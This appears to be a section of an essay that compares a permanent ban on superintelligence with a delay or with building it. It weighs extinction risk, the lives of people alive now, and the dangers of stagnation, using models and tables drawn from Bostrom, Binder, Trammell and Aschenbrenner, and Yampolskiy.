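*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) makes the best-known philosophical argument for accepting long delays. The Virgo Supercluster, the large group of galaxies that includes our own, has roughly 10^13 stars. If each could support 10 billion people, more than ten trillion possible lives would be lost for every second of delay in settling them. But extinction would rule out every life that settlement could make possible, and Bostrom calculated that lowering existential risk by one percentage point would justify a delay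 of more than 10 million years.

Galaxies last for billions of years. If people could use them for one billion years, raising the chance of having that whole period by one percentage point would be worth 1 percent of it, or 10 million years. A longer usable period would justify a longer delay. The table applies the same reasoning to other delays.

| Delay | Share of a billion-year future lost | Cut in existential risk needed to justify it |
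|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 0.00001 percent | 0.00001 points |
| 10 million years | 1 percent | 1 point |
| 500 million years | 50 percent | 50 points |
| No end | 100 percent | 100 points |

A permanent ban would lose all of that future, so cutting extinction risk by one percentage point can't make up for it. Bostrom's comparison worked because he assumed that any delay people could realistically cause would last years or decades. If a permanent ban counts as an existential catastrophe, raising the chance of permanent stagnation by one point roughly cancels the benefit of cutting extinction risk by one point.

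A total utilitarian who accepts Bostrom's figures should therefore be willing to delay superintelligence for a very long time, but oppose a permanent ban almost regardless of the danger. On those figures v is close to zero, so even a 1 percent chance that superintelligence goes well is worth more than the plateau.

Barnett also challenged the assumptions behind the argument for patience. The argument treats two settled galaxies as exactly twice as good as one and gives future people the same weight as present ones. It treats the death of everyone alive as no loss if other people replace them. It also assumes that a civilization delayed for a million years would still build something we would value, which Barnett found hard to reconcile with the belief that human values are fragile. Someone who rejects these assumptions has less reason to accept a long delay, but may also have less reason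 to think the plateau worthless.

### What about people alive now?

In a 2026 paper, Bostrom considers only people who already exist. About 170,000 of them die every day, so a world without superintelligence is not safe for them either. He compares building it to risky heart surgery for a patient who will otherwise die.

He assumes that the average living person has 40 years left. He also assumes that if superintelligence went well, medicine would keep everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, giving a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that building superintelligence kills everyone, building it lengthens the average life when (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which holds for any x below about 97 percent.

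In the three-way model, Bostrom's assumptions give v a value of 40 ÷ 1,400, or about 0.03. The result depends heavily on what people expect from superintelligence and how much they care about distant years. The table applies Bostrom's formulas to a choice between building now and never building.

| Assumptions about people alive now | v | The ban wins if the risk is above |
|---|---|---|
| 1,400 years of life instead of 40 | 0.03 | 97 percent |
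| The same, but each later year counts 3 percent less | 0.56 | 44 percent |
| The same discount, and life becomes twice as good | 0.28 | 72 percent |
| 60 years of life instead of 40, with no discount | 0.67 | 33 percent |

The 97 percent figure therefore holds only if superintelligence would extend life enormously and people value distant years as much as near ones. A person who cares somewhat more about the next few decades than about the year 3000 would prefer never building superintelligence to building it now at a risk of 44 percent. Bostrom uses a 3 percent discount in many of his calculations. The case for a ban would be stronger still if medicine slowed ageing without superintelligence, because people would then have more than 40 years to lose.

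Most of the paper is about when to build. In its simplest version, Bostrom assumes that safety research removes a fixed share of the remaining risk each year, while 2.5 percent of people die each year from other causes. His formula for the wait that gives people the most years of life on average, without any discount, produces these results:

| Risk of building today | Research removes 1 percent of the remaining risk a year | 10 percent a year | 50 percent a year |
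|---|---|---|---|
| 20 percent | Build now | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50 percent | Build now | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| 80 percent | 14 years | 14 years | 4.6 years |
| 95 percent | 31 years | 15 years | 4.8 years |

In the middle column, people build superintelligence once the risk that it kills everyone has fallen to about 19 percent, because another year of deaths would then do more harm than another year of research would prevent. Never building it is best only if the starting risk is extremely high and research hardly reduces it. At a constant risk of 99 percent, for example, building superintelligence gives people an average of 14 years of life, and never building it gives them 40.

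Discounting usually lengthens the wait, and a better quality of life shortens it. Giving extra weight to the worst-off also tends to shorten it, because people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose and less time left. In a more detailed version, where safety research speeds up once developers have the actual system to study, Bostrom often finds it best to move quickly until the system exists, then pause for months or a few years before full release. He doesn't claim his models settle policy, and he lists more than a dozen ways a pause could backfire, including secret projects, a military takeover of AI research and an unintended permanent ban.

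Critics object to what the life-year calculation leaves out. Bostrom notes that x can stand for the share of people who die instead of the chance that everyone does. A launch certain to kill 96 percent of humanity would then pass the simplest test, because the survivors' 1,400 years would raise the average from 40 to 56, though few people would call that an improvement. In the discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on the forum LessWrong, one critic predicted that people would quote the paper in favor of acceleration even though it had almost no relevance to policy. A reply in the author's voice said that this was one part of a fuller moral view and not a position he would endorse overall. In *Full speed ahead*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström called the paper's accelerationism "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Bostrom's model generally favors haste for older people,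 but Häggström, who is 58, worries that AI will kill him before he is 65.

### How dangerous is the plateau?

A permanent ban would protect people from superintelligence, but other things could still kill them. Natural dangers, such as asteroids and supervolcanoes, are the least urgent. In 2019, Andrew Snyder-Beattie and colleagues used the length of time humans have survived to estimate how high the yearly risk of natural extinction could be. If it were 1 in 14,000, our species would have had less than a one-in-a-million chance of surviving the 200,000 years it has existed. At 1 in 87,000, the chance would have been about 10 percent. The genus *Homo* has survived for about two million years, which suggests that the risk is probably below 1 in 870,000 a year, the figure that *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) cites.

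At that rate, humanity would have about a 99 percent chance of surviving natural dangers for 10,000 years. The rate is an upper bound, so the true odds are probably better.

Humanity's survival so far is weak evidence about dangers that people created only recently. In *The Precipice*, Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe within a century at about 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics and 1 in 1,000 from nuclear war, though he acknowledged that these were rough judgments. If both risks stayed constant, humanity would have about a 70 percent chance of avoiding both catastrophes for 1,000 years and a 3 percent chance of avoiding them for 10,000. Ord's estimate for AI was 1 in 10 within a century, so by his figures a ban would remove the largest single danger but leave the next largest in place.

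The danger from engineered disease could fall with better vaccines, air filters and monitoring, or rise as genetic engineering gets cheaper. A ban on superintelligence would stop none of these developments, though one that also kept weaker AI away from people who want to spread disease could help. Nuclear war is much more likely to kill a large part of humanity than all of it, but the survivors might rebuild with the ban still law and nobody to enforce it.

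These risks affect how long people should wait, even if nobody cares about living for 1,400 years. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Damon Binder weighs the risk of launching advanced AI against the other dangers people face while waiting. People should keep waiting as long as each year of safety research improves their odds of survival more than that year's other dangers worsen them. Suppose launching today carries a 20 percent risk, safety research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, and other dangers have a 0.1 percent chance of destroying humanity each year. The best time to launch would be in about 29 years, a long wait by the standards of AI companies, when the launch risk had fallen to about 1 percent. If natural extinction were the only other danger, at 1 in 870,000 a year, the best wait would be about 93 years, which is still not permanent.

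### Does stopping growth make people safer?

Trammell and Aschenbrenner used an economic model to ask whether slower technological progress lowers the chance that humanity ever destroys itself. In its simplest version, each level of technology carries its own yearly risk. As with a ban's own survival, the outcome depends on whether the yearly risks add up to a finite total. If technology stops at a level where the risk is above zero, the total is infinite and a catastrophe is certain to happen eventually. If technology keeps advancing and later levels are safer, the total may stay finite. Faster progress then shortens the time spent at the dangerous levels in between.

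The simple version doesn't explain why later technology should be safer. Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that it would be, because richer people spend more on safety. The first refrigerator improves a family's life more than the third, so as people grow richer, they give up less when they spend money on protection, and they have better lives to protect. Risk may therefore rise while people are poor and fall once they are rich, a pattern economists call a Kuznets curve. In their model, humanity has a chance of surviving forever only if the benefit of extra consumption shrinks quickly enough as people get richer.

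In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's example, the risk today is 0.1 percent a year, a figure from the economist Nicholas Stern's 2007 review of climate change. The risk rises for about 25 years and then falls, and humanity has about a 65 percent chance of surviving all future man-made dangers. Jumping ten years ahead in technology raises that chance by about 0.7 percentage points. They chose some of the numbers to make the pattern clear, so the example is not a forecast.

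In the same example, a world that stopped growing now, with risk constant at 0.1 percent a year, would take about 430 years to accumulate as much risk as the growing world would ever face. Over 200 years, stagnation might well be safer. It is the worse choice only if growth really does bring safety and people care about what happens many centuries from now.

In an early version of Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), Aschenbrenner wrote that even short-term stagnation could substantially curtail humanity's future, and in *The Risks of Stagnation (Article for Works in Progress)* he argued that "it is stagnation that is risky". He has since gone into AI investment, which gives him a financial stake in rapid progress. In the latest version of the paper, he and Trammell conclude that the risk-minimizing rate of technological growth is typically positive and could easily be high.

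Their argument is a serious objection to stopping all technology, but a much weaker one to banning superintelligence alone. It concerns growth across the whole economy, and they acknowledge that favoring vaccines over tools for engineering germs may lower pandemic risk more than speeding up or slowing down everything. A world without superintelligence could keep getting richer and spending more on safety, perhaps for a long time.

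The main result also depends on where the danger comes from. If each level of technology is dangerous for as long as people stay there, moving through it quickly makes sense. But if the danger comes from inventing something new, Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that stopping can lower the total risk, because people never run the most dangerous experiments. Supporters of a ban fear superintelligence mainly as a dangerous experiment. Once it existed, moving quickly to the next invention would not make people safe again.

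Critics also doubt that rich societies will spend enough on safety. A commenter discussing *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* argued that fear of conquest can drive governments to develop dangerous technology however rich they are. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, note that a lack of coordination could keep risk from falling. The AI race supports the critics, since some of the richest companies in history are pursuing a technology that their own leaders call dangerous.

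### If nobody could ever control it

The strongest case for a permanent ban begins with Yampolskiy's claim that controlling a superintelligence is impossible. If he is right, q never falls, and building one in 2426 would be as disastrous as building one in 2026. A conditional ban could then be lifted only by mistake, and any plateau where life is worth living would be better than building a superintelligence.

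Even if the condition for lifting a conditional ban would never truly be met, a permanent ban could be better, because judges might wrongly decide that it had been. If they had a 2 percent chance per decade of wrongly approving a superintelligence, they would have about an even chance of doing so within 350 years. They would also face constant pressure from people with sick relatives, from companies, and from governments that wanted more power. A permanent ban would have no approval process for these groups to influence.

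Nobody knows whether Yampolskiy is right, so the model adds u, the chance that superintelligence can never be made safe. Suppose that if control is possible, waiting would lower the risk to 5 percent, with a 10 percent chance of getting stuck. If control is impossible, suppose there is an even chance that the judges eventually make the fatal mistake. With v at 0.5, a permanent ban beats waiting when u is above about 62 percent. The threshold is about 9 percent with v at 0.9, and more than 99 percent with v at 0.01. So a person who greatly values ordinary human life can support a permanent ban while thinking Yampolskiy is probably wrong.

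Supporters can also defend a high v without idealizing the past. A world without superintelligence could still cure many diseases, end poverty and send people to other planets. Its people would have a great deal to lose, and most would refuse an even chance of doubling their remaining years or losing them all. Bostrom accepts that most people may value extra years less as they accumulate, though he finds that this doesn't change his overall conclusion much. He rejects the stronger view that a person who has lived about 70 years has little to gain from more, partly because old age would be so different in good health. If the stronger view is right, superintelligence would offer less to people alive now, and a child would have much more to lose from a failed launch than a grandparent would. A parent can reasonably choose a secure, ordinary life for a child over a small chance of a far better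 one.

The weakest part of that argument is the claim that the plateau would be secure. With a 0.1 percent chance of ending each year, it would last 1,000 years on average, and a secret project could end it sooner. A ban would depend heavily on vaccines, diplomacy and honest government to provide the future its supporters want. But if Yampolskiy turned out to be wrong, a later generation could repeal the ban, and it would have lost only the years of delay.

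A permanent ban that can be repealed only partly solves the problem that permanence was supposed to solve, because legislators can misjudge the danger as easily as a panel of scientists can. A ban that nobody could repeal would avoid that error, but it would prevent humanity from building superintelligence even if doing so safely proved possible. A repealable ban with no built-in condition for lifting it is a middle option that makes lifting the ban a rare political decision instead of a routine scientific one. This helps only if legislators are less likely than the panel to approve something fatal.
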